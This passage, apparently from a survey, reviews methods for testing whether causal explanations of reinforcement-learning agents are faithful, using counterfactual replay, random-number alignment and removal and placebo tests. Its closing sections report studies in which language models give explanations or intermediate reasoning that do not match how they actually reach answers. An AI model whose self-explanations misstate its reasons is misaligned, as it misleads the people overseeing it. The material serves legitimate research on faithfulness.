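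Two small models prove this in the same way as the earlier pair, in which a coin decided whether patients recovered. In both new models, the agent takes action 0 or 1, a fair coin U lands on 0 or 1, and an outcome of 1 is a win. In model A, the outcome is U whichever action the agent takes. In model B, the outcome is U after action 0 and 1 − U after action 1.

| Coin | A, action 0 | A, action 1 | B, action 0 | B, action 1 |
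|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | Loss | Loss | Loss | Win |
| U = 1 | Win | Win | Win | Loss |

Every column has one win and one loss, so experiments that record only actions and outcomes cannot distinguish the models. If the agent chose action 1 and won, the coin must have been 1 in model A, so action 0 would also have won. In model B the coin must have been 0, so action 0 would have lost. In every episode, the two models predict opposite outcomes for the action the agent didn't choose.

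### Replaying an episode

Counterfactual replay answers the question by rerunning the episode with the same luck:

1. Save the simulator's full state just before the event in question, along with the random draws it uses from then on.
2. Rerun the episode with nothing changed. If the result differs from the record, some of the randomness is not under control.
3. Restore the state and change one thing, such as the action.
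4. Run the simulator again with the same draws.
5. Give the learned model the recorded episode and the same change, and compare its answer with the replay.

In the mine example, each worker brings in 8 units from a rich seam or 2 from a poor one. In one recorded step, 12 workers raised money from 300 to 396. Replaying that step with 6 workers and the same rich seam gives 348. A model might have all the probabilities exactly right but draw a new seam, and so predict 348 or 312 with equal probability. That model would pass every intervention test in the previous sections. To answer the counterfactual correctly, it has to infer from the income of 96 that the seam was rich, and then keep it rich.

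The tester also has to decide how to choose the agent's actions after the change. Letting the policy react to the new situation shows what the agent would have achieved, while replaying the remaining actions as recorded isolates the effect of the changed action.

A deterministic simulator has no random draws to save, so a counterfactual test is the same as an intervention test from a recorded state.

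### Counterfactual distance

To score a model over many such questions, Peyrard and West define the counterfactual distance between a learned model M and a simulator S as

CD(M, S) = E_{E∼ν} E_{e∼P_E} [ ID(M | E = e, S | E = e) ]

Here E is an observed variable with value e, and ν and P_E set the weights, as μ and P_I do in the interventional distance (ID). M | E = e is the model M with its noise distribution updated by Bayes' rule, given that observation. ID compares the two updated models.

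The definition includes the case where nothing is observed, which gives the ordinary interventional distance. With d variables and equal weights, that case is one of d + 1, so

ID ≤ (d + 1) × CD

A counterfactual distance of zero therefore guarantees an interventional distance of zero. The coin models show that the reverse fails. Their interventional distance is zero, but if we observe a whole episode and then switch the action, the total variation between their answers is 1, the largest possible value. (Peyrard and West's formula observes one variable at a time. The whole episode is the more natural evidence when an explanation concerns that episode.)

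### When the random draws slip out of line

Most simulators take all their random numbers from one generator, which produces a fixed sequence for a given starting number, or seed. Reusing the seed repeats the sequence, but may not give each event the same number as before. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, illustrate the problem with a program that considers people one by one. One draw decides whether a person catches an infection and, if they do, another sets their incubation time. If a change to the simulation prevents an infection, the program skips the second draw, and the people it considers later get different numbers from the sequence.

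Suppose the sequence of draws begins 0.40, 0.20, 0.70, and a person catches the infection if their draw is below 0.5. Vaccinating person 1 lowers their threshold to 0.1.

| Draw | Without the vaccine | With the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Person 1 catches it | Person 1 escapes |
| 0.20 | Person 1's incubation time | Person 2 catches it |
| 0.70 | Person 2 escapes | Person 2's incubation time |

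Vaccinating person 1 appears to have infected person 2, although nothing in the model connects them. A strategy game would have the same fault if building barracks used one extra random number, because every later battle would then use different random numbers.

Averages over many seeds remain correct because each version of the program still receives properly random numbers. The fault is easy to miss because it affects only comparisons between individual runs.

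The remedy that Buffalo and colleagues recommend is to compute each draw from the seed and the name of the event:

draw = g(seed, event name)

A draw's name might be "infection, person 2, day 5", so that person 2 gets the same draw whatever happens to person 1. The name must not contain anything that the change could alter, such as the day's case count. Serial numbers are risky too, because one extra birth would renumber everyone born later. One proposed fix is to name children by parent and birth order. A useful test is to add a placebo vaccine that uses draws but has no effect. If any outcome changes, the draws are misaligned, but unchanged outcomes don't prove that they are aligned.

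Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, measured the effect of aligning random draws between paired simulations. Their method gives each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers and each simulated person a fixed place in that stream. In one study, they ran 500 pairs of HIV simulations, where one simulation in each pair continued a circumcision programme that protects men from infection and the other stopped it. Continuing the programme seemed to cause extra infections in many pairs when all draws came from a single generator, but in very few when the draws were aligned. Those few may be genuine, because preventing one infection can indirectly lead to others.

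Alignment also reduced the number of runs needed for a given precision, by a factor of 24 for infections averted after 5 years but only 1.4 after 50 years, when the programme had affected most of the simulated population. A long replay of a game would probably become less useful in a similar way, as fewer events in one history have a counterpart in the other.

### Answers that depend on how the program was written

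Naming events means deciding which events count as the same, and Buffalo and colleagues stress that no algorithm can make that decision. In their example, a patient has an appointment with an infectious health worker, but in the alternative history an equally infectious colleague takes the appointment. A program can assign the random draw that determines infection to the appointment or to the pair of people, and the infection rates are the same either way. If the draw belongs to the appointment, it stays the same when the colleague takes over. If it belongs to the pair, the colleague brings a new draw, and the patient may escape infection.

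The answer can depend on the code even when the event and its draw are exactly the same. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the recorded action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

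Programs commonly do this by laying the outcomes' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and choosing the outcome where a uniform draw lands. Suppose outcome 2 occurred, so the draw was between 0.25 and 0.5. If the program lists the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative action would have produced outcome 3. If it lists them as 1, 2, 4, 3, the alternative would have produced outcome 4. The counterfactual therefore depends on the order of the list, even though the probabilities stay the same.

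A replay gives the correct answer for the program as written, so an explanation that agrees with it is faithful to that simulator. But that answer may depend on a detail such as the order of a list in the code, and a player who is told that barracks would have lost the game presumably wants to learn about barracks. One precaution is to rewrite the random step in an equivalent form and replay the episode again. If the answer changes, the explanation should attribute the outcome to chance.

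### What a learned model has to assume

A learned model normally sees states, actions and outcomes but not the random draws, so its data can't determine which version of the code produced them. Nasr-Esfahany (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, warns that this problem remains even when the causal graph is known and there are no hidden common causes. Counterfactuals are identifiable if each variable depends on a single noise term and always increases with it. For other cases, Nasr-Esfahany proposes estimating the worst error a learned model's counterfactuals could have.

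Outcomes that are categories have no natural direction, so Oberst and Sontag assume a particular mechanism, the Gumbel-max model:

outcome = the j with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of outcome j, and each gⱼ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, computed as −log(−log u) from a uniform draw u. To answer a counterfactual question, the method samples sets of g values that would have produced the recorded outcome. It then keeps those values, substitutes the probabilities under the alternative action, and recomputes the outcome.

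This mechanism has a property called counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, the alternative can produce j instead only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

where p′ is the probability under the alternative. In the example with four outcomes, the ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4. The Gumbel-max model therefore rules out outcome 3, and it works out at a 77% chance of outcome 2 again and a 23% chance of outcome 4. The two programs above give outcome 3 for certain and outcome 4 for certain.

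For the fair coin, both ratios are 1, so stability requires the outcome to stay the same. The Gumbel-max model is therefore right about every episode of model A but wrong about every switched action in model B. Oberst and Sontag defend stability on the grounds that it matches causal intuition, and they acknowledge that data cannot test it. Someone with access to the simulator's random draws can test it by replaying episodes with the same draws.

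Oberst and Sontag's own experiment shows a more ordinary source of error. They learned a model from 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, leaving out glucose and diabetes, and used it to train a new treatment policy. The model's counterfactuals made the new policy look better than the old one, although it was worse. In 10% of the recorded cases, the patient died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. A closer look at one of these cases showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag use counterfactuals to find such cases for an expert to review, which is safer than presenting the counterfactuals as explanations.

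### Reporting a range

A model can avoid choosing a mechanism by reporting every answer that the known probabilities allow. Suppose the agent won, its chance of winning was p with the recorded action, and it would have been q with the alternative. Rovai (2026), in *WorldKernel*, sets out the standard limits on the probability c that the same luck would win with both actions:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(p, q)

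The chance that the alternative would have lost is (p − c) / p. For the fair coin, this can be anything from 0 to 1, and models A and B give the two extremes.

Larger average effects give narrower ranges. Suppose that, from the saved state, the agent wins 70% of games without barracks and 20% with them, and that it won the recorded game without them. Then c is at most 0.2, so the chance that building barracks would have lost the game is at least 0.5/0.7, or 71%. We can therefore say, without assuming anything about the mechanism, that the agent would probably have lost with barracks, but not that it definitely would have.

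A predictor that gives a single number can give one outside the range. In Rovai's test, a language model gave answers to questions of this kind that no mechanism could produce for 28% of the 300 causal models.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive formulas for such ranges when there are many states. In one of their examples, a transition has probability 0.6. After the recorded event, the Gumbel-max model raises this to 0.65, while the range without assumptions is 0 to 1. Assuming both counterfactual stability and what they call monotonicity narrows the range to exactly 0.6. Monotonicity means that seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the alternative history, and that failing to see a possible outcome cannot make it more likely.

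They argue that the assumptions are mild because the ranges narrow only slightly on average, for example from 0.65 to 0.55 in a grid game with unreliable movement. The example shows that the range for a particular transition can narrow to a single value. The assumptions would also exclude model B of the coin, so a range computed with them may not contain the true value. Their formulas also work without the assumptions, and an explanation should state whether it relies on them.

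A model learned from a finite log has a second source of uncertainty, because its probabilities are estimates. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) combines the two. In another version of the grid game, the average range for a policy's return was 183 to 398 with 10,000 recorded paths and 241 to 389 with a million. With the exact probabilities, it was still 249 to 387. More data can't narrow the range beyond that, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the unknown mechanism.

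They also looked for the fewest actions that would have had to change for the return to reach a target. The Gumbel-max model often gave a number too small to guarantee reaching the target under every mechanism their assumptions allow. An explanation such as "one different move would have saved the game" may therefore be true only under the mechanism the model assumed.

### The CausalVAE study

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) report large gains in counterfactual prediction from adding a causal module to existing world models in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*. The module, CausalVAE, reorganises a network's internal state into variables linked by a learned causal graph. They added it to eight world models and tested each in four simulated environments. They scored each model by the percentage of cases in which it ranked the true next observation first among several candidates.

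| Environment and model | Factual score, before → after | Counterfactual score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity, graph network (likelihood training) | 98 → 99 | 11 → 41 |
| Gravity, autoencoder (likelihood training) | 92 → 94 | 10.5 → 41 |
| Gravity, variational autoencoder (contrastive training) | 70 → 91 | 8.5 → 8.5 |
| Gravity, mean of all eight models | 89.4 → 94.5 | 12.4 → 23.7 |
| Chemistry, autoencoder (contrastive training) | 99.9 → 99.9 | 52.6 → 35.9 |

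High factual accuracy doesn't guarantee high counterfactual accuracy. Before the change, a graph network scored 98% on questions about what happened and 11% on questions about what would have happened.

The evidence for the causal module is weaker. The headline gain of 102.5% in the gravity environment is the average of eight percentage gains, two of them above 270%. The counterfactual score fell in 10 of the 32 comparisons across all four environments, and for these the results table shows a dash instead of the size of the drop. The paper lists a single random seed and gives no margins of error.

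One of the paper's experiments also suggests that most of the gain comes from the rest of the new training procedure rather than the causal module. For a graph network with contrastive training, the full method raised the counterfactual score from 11.5 to 31. Removing only the causal module lowered it to 27.7, so the module accounts for about 3 of the 19.5 points gained.

To produce each "counterfactual" target, Ding, Lai and colleagues took a recorded state, shifted a variable such as an object's position, and reran the simulator to get the next observation. They don't mention saving or reusing random draws. In the gravity environment the targets are still correct, because the equations of motion contain no randomness. But with no randomness to infer, the test there is an intervention test from a recorded state. If any of the other environments has random transitions, a rerun with new draws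 gives one possible result of the intervention, which may not be what would have happened in the recorded episode. A model could therefore do well on this benchmark without having to infer an episode's random draws, which is the step that separates models A and B.

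## Plausible but unfaithful explanations and the tests that expose them

A learned causal model can pass all the tests described so far and still produce a false explanation. Those tests compare the model's predictions with the simulator's results. An explanation picks out a few causes, leaves out the rest, and usually adds a reason for the agent's choice. Each of these steps can introduce errors, even when the model is exact.

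### How an accurate model can yield a false explanation

Explanations have to be short, so most methods prune the causal graph, and pruning can remove a cause that matters. *CausalXRL* shows how this happens in MicroRTS, a small strategy game. For each pair of variables, the method makes many estimates, across different recorded states, of how much raising one would change the other. It draws an arrow only if the middle 95% of the estimates all have the same sign. This guards against false arrows, but it also removes causes that act only some of the time. If a variable has a large positive effect in 95% of states and no effect in the other 5%, the method omits the arrow.

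One graph in the paper loses correct arrows as the rule becomes stricter. With the middle 90% of estimates, it has arrows from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red heavy units. Both disappear at 95%, the standard setting, even though bases produce workers and barracks produce heavy units under the game's rules. Without the second arrow, an explanation of why the blue player attacked a barracks could not mention the heavy units that the attack prevented. The paper describes the lost arrows as weaker or less stable. That may be true of the estimates, but it is no reason to think the dependencies don't exist.

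An explanation can also describe the game correctly but give the wrong reason for the agent's action. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. An agent starts in a room with a key and a door, and the reward is behind the door. If the door is closed, the agent needs the key. The researchers trained agent A with the door sometimes open and sometimes closed, and agent B only with the door closed. The table gives their estimates of what happens when someone sets the door open or closed, or decides whether the agent takes the key.

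| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the key when the door is set to closed | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Takes the key when the door is set to open | 51.3% | 99.6% |
| Gets the reward if made to take the key | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Gets the reward if kept from the key | 49.7% | 33.4% |

Suppose someone explains a run with a closed door by saying that the agent took the key because the door was closed and the key opens it. The causal chain from key to door to reward is real, as the last two rows show. But agent B takes the key whether the door is open or closed, so the stated reason is false for B. It is partly true for A, which takes the key about half the time even when the door is open.

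### What predicting the agent's actions shows

Researchers often support an explanatory model by showing that it predicts what the agent will do. Madumal and colleagues use each of their equations to predict the value of its variable, measure the gap between that prediction and the actual value, and guess that the agent will take the action attached to the equation with the largest gap. They expect the agent to act where the state is furthest from what a good policy would produce.

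With linear equations, this rule predicted 94.7% of actions in StarCraft II and 83.8% in CartPole. It predicted 68–70% in three other games, including the lunar lander, but only 56.9% in BipedalWalker, where the agent controls a two-legged robot. Madumal and colleagues note that their model cannot yet handle BipedalWalker's continuous actions accurately. They make the modest and reasonable claim that the results are evidence the models could be useful for explanation.

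The StarCraft figure shows that the agent's behaviour is regular and that the equations capture much of that regularity, but it needs a baseline, which the paper doesn't give. If the agent trained units in 90% of the recorded steps, always guessing "train units" would score 90%.

More importantly, the prediction rule never follows a causal chain to a reward. Someone could rewrite the explanation to say that the agent builds depots in order to destroy fewer enemy units, and the accuracy would still be 94.7%. This accuracy therefore cannot support the explanation's claim about the agent's goal. It is also weak evidence about the environment's dynamics, because the equations may describe only the agent's habits, as the depot equation probably does.

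*CausalXRL* does report baselines, a linear model and a decision tree that predict the action directly from the state.

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | *CausalXRL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar lander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The causal method was most accurate in three of the four environments, and the decision tree was more accurate in CartPole. That higher accuracy doesn't make the tree's explanation more faithful, because nothing in the tree distinguishes causes from correlates.

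Two details weaken the result further. The researchers kept only the test states where the local causal graph identified at least one cause of the action, and they don't report how many states this excluded. They also fitted a separate predictor for each cause, and each predictor also received variables that the graph does not identify as causes. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from variables that the explanation leaves out. A stricter test would use only the cited causes and count a state with no cited cause as a failure.

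The paper describes its graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour over the collected episodes and says that they do not recover the agent's internal reasoning. It also notes that experts have to specify the variables and that scaling to hundreds of variables remains difficult.

### What the studies of people show

Madumal and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a StarCraft agent's actions. They divided 120 people recruited online into four equal groups. Participants watched five clips of the agent playing, and those in the explanation groups could ask why it did or didn't take an action. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, so always answering "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

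| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, video only | 8.53 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal, with a more detailed set of actions | 10.20 |
| Causal, standard version | 10.90 |

Scores with the standard causal explanations differed significantly from scores with no explanation (p = 0.006), but the more detailed version did not differ significantly from either baseline. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the average score was 10.90 with standard causal explanations and 8.47 with no explanation, or about 5.5 and 4.2 correct predictions out of eight.

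The explanations made no significant difference to trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy player. If the agent plays badly, a faithful explanation should lower people's trust, so a rise in trust would not have been evidence of faithfulness either.

The study is good evidence that these explanations helped people predict this agent, but it doesn't show why. Participants rated their own StarCraft experience at 2 out of 5 on average, and the explanations also taught them how the game works. Knowing that depots support more units helps predict almost any competent player. Another group could have received explanations with some false arrows, or explanations generated for a different agent. If that group had improved just as much, the gain could not have come from true statements about this agent.

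The human study in *CausalXRL* is much smaller, and the paper describes it as exploratory. Eight experienced strategy-game players answered questions about what would happen next in MicroRTS. They got 8 out of 8 right when shown the local causal graph, and 4 out of 8 when shown earlier states and feature-importance scores instead. If the 16 answers were independent and the graph made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time.

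One of these sessions shows that people can accept an explanation without new evidence for it. A participant found two negative arrows in the graph hard to understand, one from heavy units to ranged units and one in the opposite direction. After the experimenter clarified them, the participant accepted them as a trade-off in what the agent produces. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, both arrows disappear from the overall graph when the rule uses the middle 99% of estimates.

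### Four tests for a finished explanation

Frameworks for evaluating explanations mostly suit models that classify fixed inputs, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) points out, and do not apply directly to agents in changing environments. A simulator nevertheless makes four simple tests possible:

1. Turn each sentence of the explanation into a prediction.
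2. Remove the cited cause and see whether the behaviour changes.
3. Change a variable that the explanation does not cite, as a placebo.
4. Run the explainer on a scrambled model or an untrained agent.

In the mining game with a clock, the player starts at step 0 with no workers and no money. It acts on the clock alone, hiring one worker at every step before step 12 and then holding. Suppose the learned causal model has the right rules for the game, and the explainer says of step 7: "The player hired because it had fewer than 12 workers. Hiring adds a worker, and more workers bring in more money."

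| Test | What the tester does | Prediction from the explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Compare hiring with holding at step 7 | 8 workers instead of 7 | As predicted |
| Prediction | Set workers to 8 instead of 7 | 5 more units of income | As predicted |
| Prediction | Read the player's log | Hires below 12 workers, holds at 12 | As predicted at every step |
| Removal | Set workers to 12 at step 7 | Holds | Hires |
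| Placebo | Set money to 1,000 at step 7 | Hires | Hires |
| Placebo | Set the clock to 20 at step 7 | Hires | Holds |
| Scrambling | Explain an untrained agent that hires at random | A different reason, or none | Same explanation |

The stated reason is false, even though it fits every action in the log and both statements about the game are true. Removing the cited cause exposes the error, and one of the placebos reveals the real cause.

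Some sentences in an explanation cannot be turned into predictions, which is a reason to reject them. Atrey and colleagues found a published claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and they could not see how anyone might disprove it. Testing each sentence separately also keeps a true part of an explanation from making an untested part seem supported. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a similar problem with verbal descriptions of a network's internal state. One common check is whether a second network can rebuild the state from the description. A description may pass this check even if it contains an unsupported clause about what the state does. Testing that clause requires changing the state and observing the output.

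A removal test can fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an explanation faithful only relative to a set of interventions, and requires that training has prepared the model for the altered states. In the mining game, a player who begins from the usual start cannot have 12 workers by step 7. A rule based on the clock will still respond sensibly to that state, but a neural network might respond unpredictably because the state is unfamiliar. It would be safer to start some games with five workers, so that the player reaches 12 by step 7 through normal play.

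Removal can also miss a genuine cause when another cause is enough to produce the same action. Suppose a different player hires if it has fewer than 12 workers or less than 500 money. At step 7 it has 7 workers and 105 money, so raising just one of these to its threshold leaves it hiring, while raising both makes it stop. When removing a cause has no effect, the tester should also remove likely substitutes along with it.

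**Placebos.** The two rows in the table show that the choice of placebo matters. Changing the money revealed nothing, so someone who tested only that would have missed the clock's effect. Good placebos are variables that move together with the cited cause in the log, because an explainer is most likely to confuse these with it. The test must change the placebo without changing the cited cause.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues made scrambling tests well known in 2018, when they randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that some saliency maps barely changed. For a causal explainer, one can shuffle the recorded incomes among the steps of the log and refit the model. The link from workers to money and the explanation's sentence about money should then both disappear.

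Madumal and colleagues' explainer would probably fail a test of this kind. Its chain of causes comes from a graph that people drew, so shuffling the data would change the numbers but not the chain. The explainer would attribute the same goal to an untrained agent that happened to build a depot as to a trained one. The importance scores from da Costa Cunha and colleagues have a similar weakness because they depend on neither the policy nor the reward. The authors support the scores by citing their agreement with domain knowledge, but an untrained agent that visited the same states would get identical scores.

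A statement about dynamics should hold for any agent, since more workers bring in more money whoever is playing. The test with an untrained agent applies to statements about the agent's reasons. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) builds a related requirement into a benchmark based on Crafter, an open-world survival game. A language model reads the explanation and predicts what a policy will do in a new state, and the explanation must reveal that policy's preferences rather than general knowledge of Crafter.

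### Testing claims about Atari agents

Atrey and colleagues showed how to turn a saliency map into a testable claim. Their template links a bright feature on the map to something the agent has learned to represent, and links that representation to a certain behaviour. In the Breakout story, the bricks are bright, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and it moves the paddle to send the ball there.

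To test the claim, they mirrored the bricks, as described earlier, and also slid them sideways by different amounts. The brightness around the tunnel weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right, so it seemed to depend more on location than on the tunnel itself. This undermines the map as evidence for the claim, but it doesn't show that the agent never aims at tunnels. Settling that would require recording where the agent sends the ball after the tunnel moves.

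The second game was Amidar, where the map was often as bright around the displayed score as around the player's character. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers tested this by changing the displayed score in one of four ways, which were resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, and making it count down from 3,000. All four reduced the agent's reward, usually because it died earlier, so the agent's play depended on the score. But the brightness around the score followed almost the same pattern as in the original game, and changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27).

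This case also shows a limit of explanations drawn from causal models of an environment. The displayed score presumably does not affect how the enemies move or which passages are open, so an accurate model of the game would have no arrow from the score to any of these. No causal chain in the model could then reveal that the agent relies on the score.

In a third test, the researchers asked whether enemies become brighter as they approach the player. Moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness. This result is less decisive than the others because one enemy did tend to be brighter when closer to the player in recorded play (a correlation of −0.28 between brightness and distance). The estimated effect of moving that enemy was about as large as this trend, but much more uncertain.

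Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but unsuitable for confirming them. They studied agents without memory and expect repeated interventions to work less well on agents that can remember earlier states.

### Agents that look alike until the environment changes

Déletang and colleagues used the same approach to choose between competing explanations of an agent's behavior. In one of their environments, the agent walks up a T-shaped maze and turns left or right to collect a reward. They trained agent A in mazes where the floor type, grass or sand, always matched the side with the reward, and agent B in mazes with every combination of floor and side.

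| Probability of going left | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the left, floor matching as in A's training | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Reward set to the left, floor independent of it | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Floor set to the type that goes with left, reward independent of it | 0.996 | 0.515 |

(The text pairs sand with the left side and the results table pairs grass with it, so one of them probably has the labels reversed. The conclusion is the same either way.)

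If we only watched agents A and B in mazes that A knows, the explanation "it went left because the reward was there" would fit both equally well. Moving the reward shows that the explanation is true of B but false of A, which follows the floor.

In another maze, the floor at the start is either grass or sand, which indicates which way to turn at the end, and the agents can see only the squares next to them. An agent without memory turned the correct way at least 97% of the time. As in Suau and colleagues' maze, its position revealed the signal, because it walked along one wall after grass and the other after sand. Shortly before the turn, the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time, but the success rate of the agent without memory dropped to 11% after grass and 0.4% after sand. "It turned left because it remembered the grass"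 would have been a plausible explanation for both agents, but it is false for the one without memory.

A third experiment shows why timing doesn't always reveal the cause. Two agents, blue and red, step left or right at the same moment. One leads and the other copies it, except that the copier moves at random 10% of the time. If the researchers only observe, the probability that blue leads stays at 50%, whatever the agents do. If they force red to step left and blue steps right, that probability rises to 82%.

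The researchers knew the answers in these experiments because they had trained most of the agents to have particular habits. Finding an unknown habit is harder. Déletang and colleagues say that inventing the right hypothesis takes ingenuity and a lot of work, and they don't know how to automate it. They also say the floor was unusually easy to spot. They give no margins of error, although each estimate comes from about 1,000 runs.

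### When a system generates its own explanation

Explanations can also come from the system they describe, and similar tests apply. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measured whether language models' explanations help people predict the models' answers to related questions. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

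Their main measure is precision:

precision = (related questions where the expected answer matches the model's) / (related questions where the explanation implies an answer)

On yes-or-no questions, precision averaged about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 50% for coin flips. As a negative control, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect bad explanations.

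They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was. Plausibility and precision had a correlation of only 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method of calculation. Different people's ratings correlated at nearly 0.4, so the near-absence of a link is not just a result of noisy ratings. Both models are now old and the 80% figure is of historical interest, but the finding about ratings still matters because it is direct evidence that choosing the explanations people like best need not produce ones that predict behaviour.

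Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested prediction without an explanation, a baseline that Chen and colleagues had not measured for their human predictors. They used a language model to predict how three smaller ones would answer a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by 3 to 4. Using a fixed template to quote the most influential sentence added 10 to 17 points, but when another language model rewrote the influential evidence as fluent prose, the gain was about 2.

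Hong and Roth also used one model's reasoning to predict other models' answers. The Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2, so about three quarters of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a different model. Most of what the reasoning supplied was therefore information about the passage and the questions. Madumal and colleagues' study leaves open the possibility that the same is true for StarCraft.

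When an explanation is part of the system, researchers can test the explanation by editing it. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, did this with a simulated agent that searches four rooms for a duck with a particular label. The agent produces a message reporting its belief about which room the duck is in. The researchers call a message correlationally faithful if it matches what the agent does next, and causally faithful if replacing it with a different message changes the agent's behaviour to match the new one.

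An ordinary decoder, which reads the belief from the agent's memory, produced messages that matched the behaviour well, but editing them could have no effect because nothing in the agent used them. Feeding the messages back into the agent made only a tiny difference, since its memory already contained the same information. Roy and colleagues then trained the agent in situations where its memory had been wiped and only the message indicated where to go. Afterwards, the agent usually went to the place given in an edited message. A significant limit is that editing a message also requires resetting the agent's memory, so the message must contain everything the agent needs to know. Roy and colleagues consider this unrealistic in more complex environments.

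A causal model learned from an agent's log is like the ordinary decoder in that the agent never reads it. Editing the model therefore cannot change what the agent does, so the tester has to change the environment instead.

### Language models and their own intermediate steps

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, edited the structures that language models write before giving an answer. In one task, for instance, a model fills in a checklist for a chemistry answer and then awards a score. The checklist fully determines the correct score, so each edit implies exactly one new answer. The researchers compared two measures:

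- **Consistency before editing:** the share of cases in which the model's answer follows from its own structure.
- **Consistency before and after editing:** the share in which this is true of both the original structure and an edited one.

A large gap between them means that the answer often agrees with the structure until someone changes the structure. Across 12 models, the gap averaged between 18 and 24 percentage points on three of the four benchmarks, and 7 points on the fourth. The largest gap came from the biggest model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, when predicting the output of a short program. Its answers followed from its own record of the program's steps 74% of the time, but only 16% of cases remained consistent after an edit.

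Such a gap may arise because the model ignores the edited structure and works from the original question, or because it uses the structure but makes a mistake. To distinguish these cases, Somov and colleagues had the model pass the structure to an external tool that computes the answer. The gap then fell below 3 points in most cases. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty with the calculation. For the programming task, however, they argue that the stronger models had been bypassing the written steps and solving the problem directly from the code.

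The tool result doesn't show that the intermediate steps mattered when the model answered by itself, because the tool changes the system. It computes the answer from whatever structure it receives, so the structure causes the answer by design. This makes adding such a tool a good way to build a system whose intermediate steps matter.

Stronger instructions to follow the edited structure had mixed effects. Training on examples of following edits worked better in several tasks, raising one model's consistency before and after editing from 52% to 73% on the chemistry task. On a fact-checking task, the same training raised that model's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its consistency before editing from 72% to 93%, but its consistency before and after editing fell from 31% to 29%. Checking only unedited outputs would have given the false impression that faithfulness had improved greatly.

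The study tested open models on tasks in which the structure determines the answer, and it ran the Qwen models with their built-in reasoning mode switched off. The rates may therefore not apply to the strongest current systems.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested 12 open models with reasoning switched on. They inserted a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of each model's reasoning and let the model continue. By their definition, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning, explanation and answer did not support the same conclusion and the model gave no reason for the change. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, they found no significant link between accuracy and faithfulness.

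That definition requires the inserted argument to change the conclusion of either the later reasoning or the answer, which is debatable. A model that spots the flaw in the argument, explains it and returns to its original answer would count as unfaithful, although its explanation may be accurate. Editing tests are easier to interpret when the edit could be true, as when someone moves the reward in a maze, than when the system has good reason to reject it.

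When an edit changes the answer, the cause may also be the presence of text rather than its content. *Why2Speak* (2026) therefore compares complete reasoning with shortened reasoning and with neutral filler. If filler changes the decision as much as the real reasoning does, the effect does not come from the reasoning's content.
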